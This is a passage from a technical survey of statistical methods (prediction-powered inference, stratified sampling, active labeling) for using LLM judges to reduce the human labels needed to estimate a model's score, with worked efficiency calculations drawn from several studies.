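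These numbers are enough to estimate what happens when one frontier model judges another of equal ability. One model's choices are the outputs under evaluation, and the other approves any choice it would have made itself. The agreement rate then equals the true score, so the weak-judge premise barely holds. At 92% accuracy and a correlation of 0.56, the judge would make the same mistake in about 60% of the cases where the model is wrong, and therefore approves those errors.

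| Comparison | Accuracy of both models | Error correlation | Factor, uniform labeling | Factor, best uneven labeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, measured | 92% | 0.56 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| RewardBench, if errors were independent | 92% | 0 | 1.71 | 3.40 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, measured | 71% | 0.60 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, if errors were independent | 71% | 0 | 1.18 | 1.21 |

If errors were independent, uneven labeling on RewardBench would save 71% of the labels. The measured correlation reduces the saving to 23%. The calculation uses only the judge's choice, so a useful confidence score could raise both figures.

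Picking a judge that makes different mistakes from the model isn't enough if the judge is much less accurate. On RewardBench, the errors of frontier and open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the open-weight judges were right just 66% of the time. If one of them judged a model with 92% accuracy, the factors would be about 1.02 and 1.05, and the judge's rejections would nearly always be its own mistakes.

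### How often confident verdicts are wrong

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements of judges' confidence. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. The paper compares it with general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, which reported their own probabilities. In the table, a verdict counts as confident if its probability is at least 0.9. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers to difficult questions, and one answer in each pair is objectively correct.

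| Judge and benchmark | Verdicts that are right | Confident verdicts that are wrong | Factor, uniform labeling | Factor, best uneven labeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, JudgeBench | 93.1% | 2.0% | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| JEV, JudgeBench | 78.6% | 6.5% | 1.6 | 1.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra, RewardBench | 92.5% | 3.5% | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| JEV, RewardBench | 92.5% | 2.1% | 4.2 | 5.6 |

The factors in the last two columns follow from the published error rates. For GPT-6 on JudgeBench, the rates imply about 300 confident verdicts with 6 errors and 50 less confident ones with 18 errors. The residual variance v is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 in the first group and 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.2304 in the second. Because the two answers appear in random order, the first is better about half the time, so the variance without a judge is 0.25. The average of v is 0.0497, which gives a uniform factor of 0.25 / 0.0497 = 5.0. The average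 of √v is 0.189, which gives an uneven factor of 0.25 / 0.189² = 7.0.

On RewardBench, JEV and GPT-6 are equally accurate, but 21% of JEV's errors are confident, compared with 41% of GPT-6's. JEV therefore has the higher factor under uneven labeling, even though its factor under uniform labeling is slightly lower.

Three of these four cases save well over half the labels, but none of them has a weak judge. With a true score of 0.5, any judge that agrees with the key more than half the time counts as strong. The JudgeBench answers also came from GPT-4o, a much older model than GPT-6. The table therefore applies to close contests between models that the judge can grade reliably. It doesn't measure how often GPT-6 would be confidently wrong when grading a model better than itself.

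Confidence is a poorer guide on other material and for other judges:

- On JudgeBench, 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were confident, so at least about 9% of its confident verdicts must have been wrong.
- RM-Bench varies the writing style of good and bad answers. JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 1.5% of the time when the better answer was also the more elaborate one, and 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was.
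- On 200 free-form responses with no reference text to check against, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 were right only 54–56% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91 to 0.96. Even 56% gives a factor of only 1.01, and JEV's confidence didn't separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones at all.

The way an evaluator obtains the confidence score also matters. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that the probability a judge assigns to its verdict often exceeds 0.999 when it has to answer in a fixed data format. The paper reports AUROC, here the chance that a random correct verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 means no information. For three Qwen3.5 judges, AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49, so wrong verdicts tended to have higher confidence. A value of 0.32 is as informative as 0.68 once the evaluator has recalibrated the scores, but 0.49 provides almost no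 information. The paper's alternative method derives confidence from the checks in the judge's written reasoning. It reached 0.56 to 0.70 for the same judges and 0.66 to 0.80 for GPT-5.4-mini.

Models can also be confident in the errors they share. In a small comparison on GPQA, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found 12 questions on which GPT-4.1 and Claude gave the same wrong answer, with average confidence of about 0.85 and 0.78, respectively. The overlap in wrong answers was not statistically significant.

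### Errors in the answer key

Some apparent mistakes by judges are mistakes in the benchmark's labels. On HaluEval, which tests whether an answer agrees with supplied evidence, 10% of GPT-6's confident verdicts contradicted the official labels. In a subset of 240 answers, a human reviewer rechecked the disputed cases without seeing the labels or the verdicts. After the recheck, only 4 of GPT-6's 32 apparent errors and 10 of JEV's 30 still counted as errors. If the full dataset is similar, closer to 1% of GPT-6's confident verdicts were wrong.

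Faulty labels also inflate the measured overlap between models' errors, because several good judges will all contradict the same wrong label. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their test of JEV's confident errors with more expensive language models as judges. The median verdict of three such models matched JEV's on 82 of 83 errors. The models may share a blind spot, some of the labels may be wrong, or both. The answer key was much more reliable on JudgeBench. The reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57 of its 69 disagreements with JEV and with JEV on only one, so bad labels don't explain JEV's low factor there.

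### Which way judges err

The ideal weak judge makes errors only by rejecting good outputs. Small open-weight judges tend to err in the opposite direction. For the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which tests judges on the psychological safety of chatbot replies, describes a much worse case. Three open-weight models gave almost every reply a score of 4 or 5 and caught between 0% and 2% of the safety failures. A judge that rejects only 2% of bad outputs has a factor of at most 1.02 with either kind of labeling, even if it never rejects a good one. (The difference between a 4 and a 5 might still carry some information.)

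Access to evidence can make a judge more accurate. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters graded a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to factual questions. They were right 60–78% of the time without retrieved documents and 68–82% of the time with them.

A judge with the official answer in front of it came closest to the ideal pattern. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two human raters checked such a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions:

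| | Good by human rating | Bad by human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% |

More than nine in ten of the judge's errors were rejections of good answers, often because the answer was correct but lacked detail. Only 1.4% of its approvals were wrong. The average of √v is √(0.612 × 0.009) + √(0.108 × 0.271) = 0.245. The best uneven labeling therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 3.35, a saving of 70%, compared with a factor of 2.34, or 57%, for uniform labeling.

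This judge is too strong for the weak-judge premise, since its agreement rate is 88% and GPT-4o's true score is 72%. It also needs an official answer for every question. If experts had to write those answers first, that work could cancel out much of the saving in labels.

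## Experiments comparing uncertainty-guided with uniform labeling

The factors so far assume that the evaluator knows how reliable each kind of verdict is. In real evaluations, the evaluator has to estimate this. The studies below test how well that works, mostly by hiding the labels of a fully labeled dataset and revealing only those the method selects.

Few of the studies report the judge's agreement rate, but there are two indirect ways to check the premise that the judge is weaker than the model. First, if uniform labeling with the judge has a factor above 2, the premise must be false. Second, the evaluator can call whichever label is more common "good", because the share of bad outputs is exactly as hard to estimate as the share of good ones. The premise is then false if the judge is more accurate than always guessing that label.

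### A policy that includes the judge's cost

Angelopoulos and colleagues use a budget that covers both the judge's verdicts and trusted labels, and the evaluator also decides how many items the judge should grade. Their optimal policy is the square-root rule with √u, where u is the expected squared error of the judge's score on an item. Items with √u above a threshold, which a simple grid search finds, always get a label.

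In the running example, suppose a verdict costs 1% as much as a human label and the evaluator uses recalibrated probabilities. The best uniform policy has humans label 18% of the judged outputs and saves 15% of the total cost compared with human labels alone. The best active policy has them label 13% of approved outputs and 34% of rejected ones, which saves 31%. With free verdicts, the savings would be 24% and 39%, so even a 1% verdict cost reduces them noticeably.

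### Simulations with binary labels

In the simulations with binary labels, each item has its own probability u that the judge's verdict is wrong, and the policy knows u. Active labeling gains more when u varies more across items. It can gain a lot even when the judge's error rate is above b(1 − b), where uniform labeling with the raw verdicts saves nothing. A weak judge's error rate is always above this threshold.

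The largest gain comes when u is either 0 or 1 for every item, so that the policy knows exactly which verdicts are wrong. It then sends only those items to humans and accepts all other verdicts. The result is as precise as labeling every item, but the share of items that humans label is only the judge's error rate. The mean squared error, relative to that of human labels alone at the same cost, therefore can't fall below the judge's error rate. With an error rate of 12%, as in the running example, the factor is at most 8.3. (This floor applies to weak judges. The formula in the paper's appendix allows lower ratios when the error rate is below b(1 − b).)

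Active labeling can improve less on uniform labeling when the judge is accurate, because u is then nearly always close to zero and can't vary much. It gained more in the simulations with normally distributed labels and unbounded errors, which don't have this restriction.

### Why the oracle is too optimistic

On real data, Angelopoulos and colleagues also ran an "oracle" policy, which replaces the expected error with the actual difference between the label and the judge's score. It often did much better than the policy that used estimated uncertainty, and they conclude that better uncertainty estimates could bring large gains.

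However, no judge could close much of this gap. If the judge's score is 0.8, an error of 0.2 means the label is 1, and an error of 0.8 means it is 0. Anyone who knows the errors can therefore work out the labels without humans, except where the score is exactly 0.5.

In the running example, the 8,400 approved outputs look the same to the evaluator, so it must give them all the same chance of being labeled. The oracle would label the 300 bad ones among them 27 times as often as the good ones. Its factor would be 4.8, compared with 1.63 for the best policy that uses only the judge's verdicts. A fairer benchmark than the oracle would use the average error among items with the same judge report.

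### Chatbot Arena and three other datasets

The main experiment used 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' responses, to estimate how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1. The trusted labels came from another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, by majority vote over ten evaluations. The judge was Gemma 3 4B, which the researchers had fine-tuned to predict Gemini's choices on comparisons between other models. They measured the judge's uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability that GPT-4 wins.

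For a root mean squared error of 5 percentage points, active labeling needed about 40% of the budget that Gemini's labels alone would have required, which cuts total cost by a factor of about 2.5. The paper gives neither the judge's agreement rate nor GPT-4's win rate, but active labeling added little to uniform labeling here, so uniform labeling must also have cut the cost by a factor close to 2.5. That is impossible when the judge is weaker than the model it grades. This judge probably wasn't weaker, which isn't surprising because it was trained to imitate Gemini, the source of the labels.

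Active labeling added little because the estimated uncertainty varied little. As p goes from 0.5 to 0.9, √(p(1 − p)) only falls from 0.5 to 0.3. To create more variation, the researchers also tested a subset containing only the most certain quarter and the most uncertain quarter of the comparisons. Active labeling gained much more over uniform labeling there, but it still needed about 50% of the baseline budget. The judge was close to guessing on half of the subset, which probably limited the overall saving.

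In these two tests, the researchers took the policy's settings from comparisons between other models. When no such data exist, they label the first 200 items to estimate the settings. Both the active method and the baseline use these labels, and the plots exclude them from the budget. Reaching an error of 5 points without a judge takes at most 100 labels, so labeling 200 items first only makes sense for much more precise estimates.

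Results on the other datasets were mixed, and the premise can't be checked on any of them:

- **Attributed question answering.** Humans had labeled whether answers were correct and supported by a source, and the judge was an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. Active labeling was only slightly better than uniform labeling.
- **ImageNet.** An image classifier's confidence in its own answers served as the judge's score. Both kinds of labeling saved a lot, with little difference between them.
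- **Seahorse.** The labels were human ratings of whether summaries were faithful to their sources. The judge was so uninformative that even the oracle saved little.

### Savings above 80%

Zrnic and Candès report that active labeling can save over 80% of the labels. Their predictors are conventional machine-learning models and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, so none of these experiments involves an LLM judge.

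| What they estimated | Predictor | Saved against human labels alone | Saved against uniform PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | XGBoost, from respondents' backgrounds | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | XGBoost, from respondents' backgrounds | over 70% | about 25% |
| Effect of age on income in census data | XGBoost, with a second model predicting its errors | about 80% | over 60% |
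| Odds ratio between two protein properties | AlphaFold | over 75% | 20–25% |

In the Biden survey, active labeling saved 85% of the labels, a 6.7-fold reduction. It improved on uniform PPI by a factor of only 1.33, so uniform PPI alone must have reduced the labels about 5-fold. The same calculation for the Trump survey gives about 2.5-fold. Uniform PPI's reduction exceeds 2-fold in both surveys, so neither meets the weak-judge premise.

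A factor of 5 would also require XGBoost to predict at least 95% of respondents' answers correctly, because plain PPI's variance per label is at least the predictor's error rate, and the variance without predictions is at most 0.25. The paper gives no accuracy figures, but 95% seems very high for predicting an opinion from background information such as age, education and party. The 25% saving against PPI is therefore probably the more reliable guide.

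The census experiment has the largest gain over PPI, but the two-fold bound doesn't cover it, because it estimates a regression coefficient and incomes aren't binary. Prediction errors can be huge for a few people, so active labeling can help much more.

### Where the gain over PPI came from

The 25% gain in the surveys is hard to explain. Zrnic and Candès set each person's chance of being surveyed in proportion to the estimated probability that the predictor's yes-or-no answer is wrong. This probability equals the expected squared error, and sampling in proportion to it, rather than to its square root, gives the same variance as uniform PPI even when the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

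For example, suppose that 80% of the predictions have a 1% chance of being wrong, and the other 20% have a 30% chance. In a very large pool, the variance per label is:

| Labeling rule | Variance per label |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.068 |
| Proportional to the chance of error | 0.068 |
| Equal mixture of these two | 0.036 |
| Proportional to the square root | 0.036 |

Zrnic and Candès mix in uniform labeling, which may well have produced most of the gain, because it brings their labeling rule closer to the optimal one.

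Another version of the survey experiment started with a predictor trained on only ten responses. The reported figures imply that active labeling with this predictor needed about 17% more labels than uniform PPI. When the predictor was retrained after every 100 new responses, active labeling needed about 30% fewer labels than PPI for Biden and 35% fewer for Trump.

But the PPI baseline kept using the original predictor, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of retraining from the benefit of choosing whom to survey. Sfyraki and Wang's rerun changed only how much the labeling depended on uncertainty, and uniform labeling did slightly better than the equal mixture. This suggests that the gain came from retraining.

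### GPT-4o's stated confidence

In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to annotate texts and then state the probability that each answer was correct. They found that these probabilities can help choose which texts humans should label.

Li and colleagues reused these annotations to test robust sampling, which mixes uncertainty-guided and uniform labeling in proportions that depend on the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The three tasks were to estimate the share of right-leaning news articles, the share of headlines containing misinformation, and the effect of hedging on whether a request seems polite. The baseline was uniform PPI.

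Ordinary active labeling, which selects items for labeling with probability proportional to one minus the stated confidence, often gave wide intervals. Robust sampling was essentially never worse than active or uniform labeling and was sometimes much better than both. The researchers only plotted these comparisons, so the exact size of the differences is not available.

The poor results of ordinary active labeling make sense given the calculation above. For the share of misinformation, its rule can't beat uniform PPI even with perfectly calibrated confidence, and overconfidence makes its estimates worse. In the example with 1% and 30% error rates, if the predictions with 99% confidence are right only 95% of the time, active labeling's variance is almost three times that of uniform PPI.

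The paper doesn't report whether GPT-4o was more accurate than always guessing the more common label, so it's unclear whether the premise held for the two shares. The politeness task estimates a regression coefficient, so the two-fold bound doesn't apply to it.

Li and colleagues also repeated the Biden survey experiment with a neural network as the predictor. When the network had little training data, active labeling did worse than uniform labeling and its results varied much more. In the version where a burn-in sample supplied the error estimates, active labeling overtook uniform labeling as that sample grew. Robust sampling matched or beat both at every burn-in size.

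### Odds ratios in medical images

OPAL learns a smooth curve that maps an item's uncertainty to its chance of being labeled, and has mainly been used to estimate odds ratios. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* compares it with human labels alone, uniform PPI, and an equal mix of uniform labeling and Zrnic and Candès's proportional rule.

The largest dataset contains chest X-rays from 19,596 patients. The experiment used a neural network's predictions to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients under and over 40. OPAL's estimate was nearly as precise as one made from three times as many human labels without predictions. The proportional rule came second and uniform PPI third.

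Part of this gain may come from labeling more of the younger patients. Only a fifth of the patients were under 40, and few of those had enlarged hearts, so uniform labeling produces a noisy estimate for this group. Moving labels to the younger group would give a factor of about 1.86 even without predictions. OPAL can benefit from this because it minimizes the variance of the odds ratio, but an evaluator who wants one average score can't.

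A smaller experiment compares how common a subtype of breast cancer is in Black and White women. Only 159 of the 932 patients had the subtype, so always guessing that a patient doesn't have it would be right 83% of the time, while the classifier was right about 80% of the time. This is the clearest case in these studies where the weak-judge premise held, at least for the classifier's yes-or-no predictions. The proportional rule saved almost no labels. OPAL did better, but here too, moving labels between the two groups would by itself give a factor of 1.36.

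OPAL also came first in a test with 2,300 headlines about global warming, which used predictions and confidence scores from Gligorić and colleagues' data. In the AlphaFold experiment, every method that used predictions, including uniform PPI, had a factor of at least 2.

In a simulation, OPAL with about 2,000 labels was as precise as 3,500 uniform labels when it used the true uncertainties, but only as precise as 2,750 when it used estimates. Estimating the uncertainties therefore lowered the ratio of uniform labels to OPAL labels from 1.75 to about 1.4. With estimated uncertainties, both uniform PPI and the proportional rule were less precise than human labels alone.

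### Stopping as soon as the estimate is precise enough

Evaluators often want to watch the results come in and stop once the confidence interval is narrow enough. Ordinary confidence intervals are invalid when evaluators do this. The method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* gives intervals that are valid whenever the evaluator stops. On Chatbot Arena, with three LLM judges guiding the choice of items to label, it needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the strongest competing method.

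This saving of 21% can't be compared with the two-fold bound, because it isn't measured against uniform human labeling. An ordinary 95% interval of the same width needs 385 uniform labels and no judge. Being able to stop at any time can therefore add more labels than the judge saves.

### Strata from a smaller model's answers

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* uses a smaller surrogate model instead of a judge. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the method measures how much the meaning of its answers varies (semantic entropy). Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the rest are split into four strata of equal size. The method selects questions without using the evaluated model's answers, so that model only has to answer the selected ones.

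The baseline is uniform human labeling, and benchmark answer keys stand in for the human labels.

| Benchmark | Surrogate → evaluated model | Uniform labels | Labels with strata | Saved | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen-3.5 4B → 9B | 200 | 144 | 28% | 1.39 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3.5 2B → 4B | 340 | 266 | 22% | 1.28 |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano → GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 27% | 1.36 |
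| MMBench (images and text) | Qwen-3-VL 2B → 4B | 80 | 68 | 15% | 1.18 |

The surrogate was the weaker model in every pair, so these experiments resemble the weak-judge setting. The premise that the judge is weaker than the model it grades can't be checked, because the surrogate doesn't grade the evaluated model's answers.

A further test on MMLU-Redux separates the effect of the strata from the effect of the quotas. Proportional quotas lowered the mean squared error by 9% on average, quotas based on the surrogate's consistency by 16%, and quotas based on the true standard deviation within each stratum by 17%. The true-deviation quotas are a realistic benchmark, unlike the oracle of Angelopoulos and colleagues, because they use only group averages. They gained only one percentage point over the consistency-based quotas, so better quotas would have helped very little. The main limitation is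 that the surrogate's uncertainty doesn't separate the evaluated model's right answers from its wrong ones well enough.

The quotas were also conservative, because the formula adds a constant of 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation. That standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so no stratum's labeling rate can be more than 1.67 times another's. Without such a constant, small errors in the estimates would affect the quotas more.

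The same uncertainty scores did not help when the researchers used them to choose questions one by one. They adapted the method of *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a surrogate model that needs little compute to choose questions, then weights each result according to the question's chance of selection. On free-text answers, this method did not beat uniform labeling on any of the four benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about a question the evaluated model does poorly on.

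### Factors against both baselines

The table below converts the reported savings into efficiency factors. None of the factors above 2 comes from an experiment in which the judge is known to have been weaker than the model it graded.

| Experiment | Against uniform human labeling | Against uniform PPI | Weak-judge premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelopoulos and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | about 2.5 (total cost, AI labels) | slightly above 1 | probably failed |
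| Same, most and least certain quarters only | about 2 (total cost, AI labels) | clearly above 1 | can't be checked |
| Zrnic and Candès, Biden survey | over 6.7 | about 1.33 | failed |
| Same, Trump survey | over 3.3 | about 1.33 | failed |
| Same, census coefficient | about 5 | over 2.5 | doesn't apply |
| Same, AlphaFold odds ratio | over 4 | 1.25–1.33 | can't be checked |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o annotations, robust sampling | not reported | about 1 or higher | can't be checked |
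| OPAL, chest X-ray odds ratio | nearly 3 | above 1 | can't be checked |
| Proportional rule, breast cancer odds ratio | about 1 | not reported | held |
| Semantic-entropy strata, four benchmarks | 1.18–1.39 | not tested | weaker surrogate, but no verdicts |

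## Experiments with strata built from judge scores

Fisch and colleagues tested stratified PPI on three human-labeled datasets, dividing each into ten equal-sized strata by the judge's score. They ran PPI with a separate λ in each stratum. They tried proportional quotas and quotas set by Neyman allocation, for which they computed the standard deviations from the judge's probabilities. This calculation needs no human labels, but it assumes the judge's probabilities are accurate.

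Two of the datasets are Seahorse (2,727 summaries by one system) and AttributedQA, on which Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested active labeling. The third has 16,743 galaxy images, used to estimate the share of spiral galaxies. The table shows how much narrower the confidence intervals were than with human labels alone, at the points where stratified PPI improved most on ordinary PPI. The efficiency factors are calculated from these widths.

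| Dataset | Narrower with PPI | Narrower with stratified PPI | Factor, PPI | Factor, stratified PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse | 10% | 20% | 1.23 | 1.56 |
| AttributedQA | 20% | 30% | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| Galaxies | 25% | 35% | 1.78 | 2.37 |

The paper also reports that 300 labels with a judge on Seahorse give about the same precision as 600 without one. Saving a factor of 2 would require intervals 29% narrower, which doesn't fit well with the 20% in the table. Intervals 20% narrower correspond to a factor of 1.56, so the true factor is probably between 1.56 and 2.

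Judge-guided quotas accounted for about 10 percentage points of the narrowing on the galaxy images. They added less on the two text datasets.

### Replays that change one thing at a time

Stratified PPI combines strata, a correction and a choice of quotas, so its total gain doesn't show which of them matters. Liu and colleagues measured their effects separately, again by hiding the labels of fully labeled datasets. In the main experiments, each method could use labels for a quarter of the pool.

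Three of the datasets contain human preferences between two responses: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3.8 27B served as judges. Each judge scored every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two scores to reduce any bias toward the first response.

The fourth dataset is the full version of AttributedQA, from *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022). It covers 19 systems that answered the same 1,000 questions and cited a Wikipedia paragraph for each answer. The label is 1 if a majority of five human raters found that the paragraph fully supported the answer. The judge, a T5 model called AutoAIS, estimates the probability that the label is 1. Across systems, its average scores have a correlation of 0.96 with the human averages, but Bohnet and colleagues found a much lower and more variable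 correlation on individual answers.

From here on, "error" means mean squared error, and the baseline is the stratified human mean with ten strata and proportional quotas.

### What the strata save by themselves

Plain human labeling had 1.07 to 1.62 times the baseline's error on the preference datasets and 1.48 to 2.96 times on the question-answering systems. The strata alone save 5–29% of the labels on preferences and 24–50% on question answering, according to the finite-pool formula.

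This gain depends on informative scores. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores, the average error with strata was within 0.2% of the error without strata.

Using more strata doesn't always help. HelpSteer3 has four task groups, so ten strata per group make 40 strata in total. With 100 labels, 30 of those strata get only two labels each. Five strata per group gave a slightly lower error than ten with Qwen as the judge.

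### Correcting the estimate adds little

After stratifying, the evaluator can still use the judge's scores to correct the average in each stratum, as PPI does. Liu and colleagues calculated the best coefficients from the complete set of human labels to find the most that a linear correction could add. These coefficients lowered the error by only 1.00–5.27%. When the method estimated the coefficients from the labels it had collected, the most stable version's effect ranged from lowering the error by 2.5% to raising it by 0.5%.

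The correction adds so little because the strata already capture most of the information in the scores. Without strata, a linear correction lowered the error on preferences by up to 38%, which equals the largest gain from ten strata (1 − 1/1.62).

Estimating a separate coefficient in every stratum can increase the error substantially when labels are scarce. With labels for 5% of the pool, it raised the error by 14–20% on question answering and by 30–106% on preferences, compared with averaging the human labels in each stratum. Fisch and colleagues also use a separate coefficient per stratum, so most of their improvement over PPI probably came from the strata.

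### Unequal quotas: the best and worst cases

Liu and colleagues next kept the strata and the human averages but replaced the proportional quotas with judge-guided ones, computed much as Fisch and colleagues computed theirs. The error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems. Across all 19, the change in error ranged from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase. On preferences, it ranged from a 7.1% decrease to a 3.9% increase.

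The table shows five of the systems. The last two columns give the number of plain human labels that would match the precision of 250 labels in strata.

| System | True score | Error of plain labeling (baseline = 1) | Error with judge-guided quotas (baseline = 1) | Plain labels matched, proportional quotas | Plain labels matched, judge-guided quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTR-2 | 26.0% | 2.74 | 0.51 | 478 | 644 |
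| Post-7 | 47.4% | 2.96 | 0.67 | 497 | 594 |
| RTR-10 | 65.5% | 1.74 | 0.95 | 367 | 378 |
| RTR + reranking | 71.4% | 1.48 | 1.51 | 330 | 246 |
| Post + reranking | 59.0% | 1.67 | 1.72 | 358 | 245 |

RTR-2 is the best case. It finds passages by keyword search and answers from the top result, which often fails to support the answer. In each of the five strata with the lowest scores, all 100 answers had the same human label, almost certainly 0. Proportional quotas put half of the 250 labels in these strata, although one label from each would be enough. The judge's scores there were low enough that the judge-guided rule moved many of those labels to strata where the outcomes varied.

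The worst case is Post + reranking, in which a large language model writes the answer from memory, a search retrieves 50 passages, and the system cites the passage that AutoAIS scores highest. In the top stratum, the judge's scores were close to 1, but human raters accepted only 77% of the answers. The judge-guided rule cut this stratum's quota from 25 labels to 5.

The cost is easy to calculate. The stratum holds a tenth of the pool, and its labels have a standard deviation of 0.423. Its contribution to the error is therefore

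- with 25 labels: 0.1² × 0.423² × (1/25 − 1/100) = 0.00005
- with 5 labels: 0.1² × 0.423² × (1/5 − 1/100) = 0.00034

The total error rose from about 0.00043 to 0.00075, so this one stratum accounts for roughly nine tenths of the increase. The typical error of the estimated score rose from 2.1 to 2.7 percentage points, about the same as with 250 plain human labels and no judge.

RTR + reranking, the other system that did much worse with judge-guided quotas, also lets AutoAIS choose the passage, which probably explains both failures. Choosing the highest of 50 scores favors passages that the judge overrates, so a score near 1 no longer reliably means that the passage supports the answer. Bohnet and colleagues saw the same effect in the averages, where human raters scored the reranked systems lower than AutoAIS would have predicted. They therefore left out these systems' AutoAIS scores and recommend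 separating the judge's use inside a system from its use in evaluation. Before using a judge's confidence to set quotas, an evaluator should find out whether the evaluated model was optimized against that judge.

### Converting the RTR-2 result into labels

With judge-guided quotas, RTR-2's error is 0.505 times the baseline. Plain human labeling has 2.743 times the baseline error, so the error falls by a factor of

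2.743/0.505 = 5.43.

This doesn't mean that 250 labels do the work of 5.43 × 250 = 1,358, because the pool contains only 1,000 answers. The finite-pool formula gives

250 × 5.43/(1 + 4.43 × 250/1,000) = 644 plain labels.

The efficiency factor is 644/250, or about 2.6, and the saving is 61%. Proportional strata account for 228 of the 394 labels saved, and the judge-guided quotas account for the other 166.

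The small pool lowers the factor. With the same strata and quotas in a very large pool, it would be about 4.4. In the experiments with only 50 labels, the factor was about 3.4, because the minimum of two labels per stratum takes up a larger share of such a small budget.

At 250 labels, only two other systems had a factor above 2 with judge-guided quotas: Post-7 with 2.4 and Post-5 with 2.3.

### Was the judge weaker than the systems?

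Liu and colleagues don't report how often AutoAIS agrees with the human raters, but the weak-judge premise can't hold for RTR-2. The premise requires an agreement rate of at least one half and no higher than the true score, and RTR-2's true score is 26%.

Calling the unsupported answers "good" instead gives a true score of 74%. With a weak judge, uniform labeling would have a factor of at most 2 × 0.74 = 1.48. Yet proportional strata, which use the judge's scores without sending extra labels anywhere, reduce the variance by a factor of 2.74. The judge must therefore be stronger. Its soft agreement is at least

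1 − 2 × (0.26 × 0.74)/2.743 = 0.86,

well above 0.74.

The same comparison rules out a weak judge for all 19 systems. The closest case is RTR + reranking, whose variance ratio of 1.48 is only slightly above the limit of 1.43. The AttributedQA result of Fisch and colleagues is for one of these systems with the same kind of judge, so that judge isn't weaker than the model it grades either. The factor of 2.6 for RTR-2 is good evidence that strata and quotas can save more than half the labels with a capable judge, but it doesn't contradict what the theory implies about weak ones.

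For the preference datasets and Seahorse, the premise can't be checked because the papers report neither the judges' agreement rates nor the true scores. The preference labels also include ties or averages of several votes, so the two-fold bound doesn't strictly apply to them. Savings on the preference datasets still stayed below half. The largest saving was on HelpSteer3 with Qwen as the judge, where judge-guided quotas had a factor of 1.47. Quotas calculated from all the human labels would have raised it only to 1.51, or to about 1.77 in a very large pool. On AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, the best possible quotas would have lowered the error by 1–3% compared with proportional ones.

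### Making the quotas less extreme

Overconfidence extends beyond the reranked systems. Liu and colleagues recomputed the quotas after making all the judges' probabilities more or less extreme. Sharpening, which turns a probability of 0.80 into 0.94, raised the error in 26 of 27 combinations of dataset, judge and system. Softening, which turns 0.80 into 0.67, lowered the error in 20 of the 27, mostly by moving the quotas closer to proportional.

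Fisch and colleagues had a similar problem on Chatbot Arena. They asked Gemini Ultra for ten verdicts on each comparison and used the average as both the score and the confidence. These scores were poorly calibrated, and the resulting quotas became too aggressive as the number of labels grew.

A simple safeguard is to distribute a fifth of the labels proportionally and the rest by the judge's probabilities. In Liu and colleagues' replays, this mixture had a lower error than proportional quotas for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, compared with 13 for purely judge-guided quotas. The two exceptions were again the reranked systems, but their errors rose by 15% and 25% instead of 51% and 72%. The change did not increase the error for RTR-2.

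The evaluator could also use the first fifth of the labels as a pilot to decide where to send the rest. Quotas based only on the judge's errors in the pilot did worse than the mixture for all 19 systems, because five labels per stratum give a very noisy estimate of the stratum's variability. Averaging these quotas with the judge-guided ones did better than the mixture for 17 systems, with a median reduction in error of 7%. On preferences, averaging helped in only one of eight cases.

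The pilot also made the confidence intervals less reliable. When early labels influence how many more labels a stratum gets, averaging all the labels in that stratum can bias the estimate. With the averaged quotas, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score in only 88–94% of the replays. Intervals can also be unreliable with fixed quotas when strata are small. With 100 labels and purely judge-guided quotas, the intervals for Post + reranking contained the true score only 86% of the time.

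### Active labeling against score strata

In tests by Li and colleagues, their robust sampling method, which mixes uncertainty-based and uniform labeling after a pilot, matched or beat both. Liu and colleagues compared it with two baselines on the question-answering systems. One used the same pilot and correction but labeled the remaining items uniformly. The other was the stratified human mean with proportional quotas.

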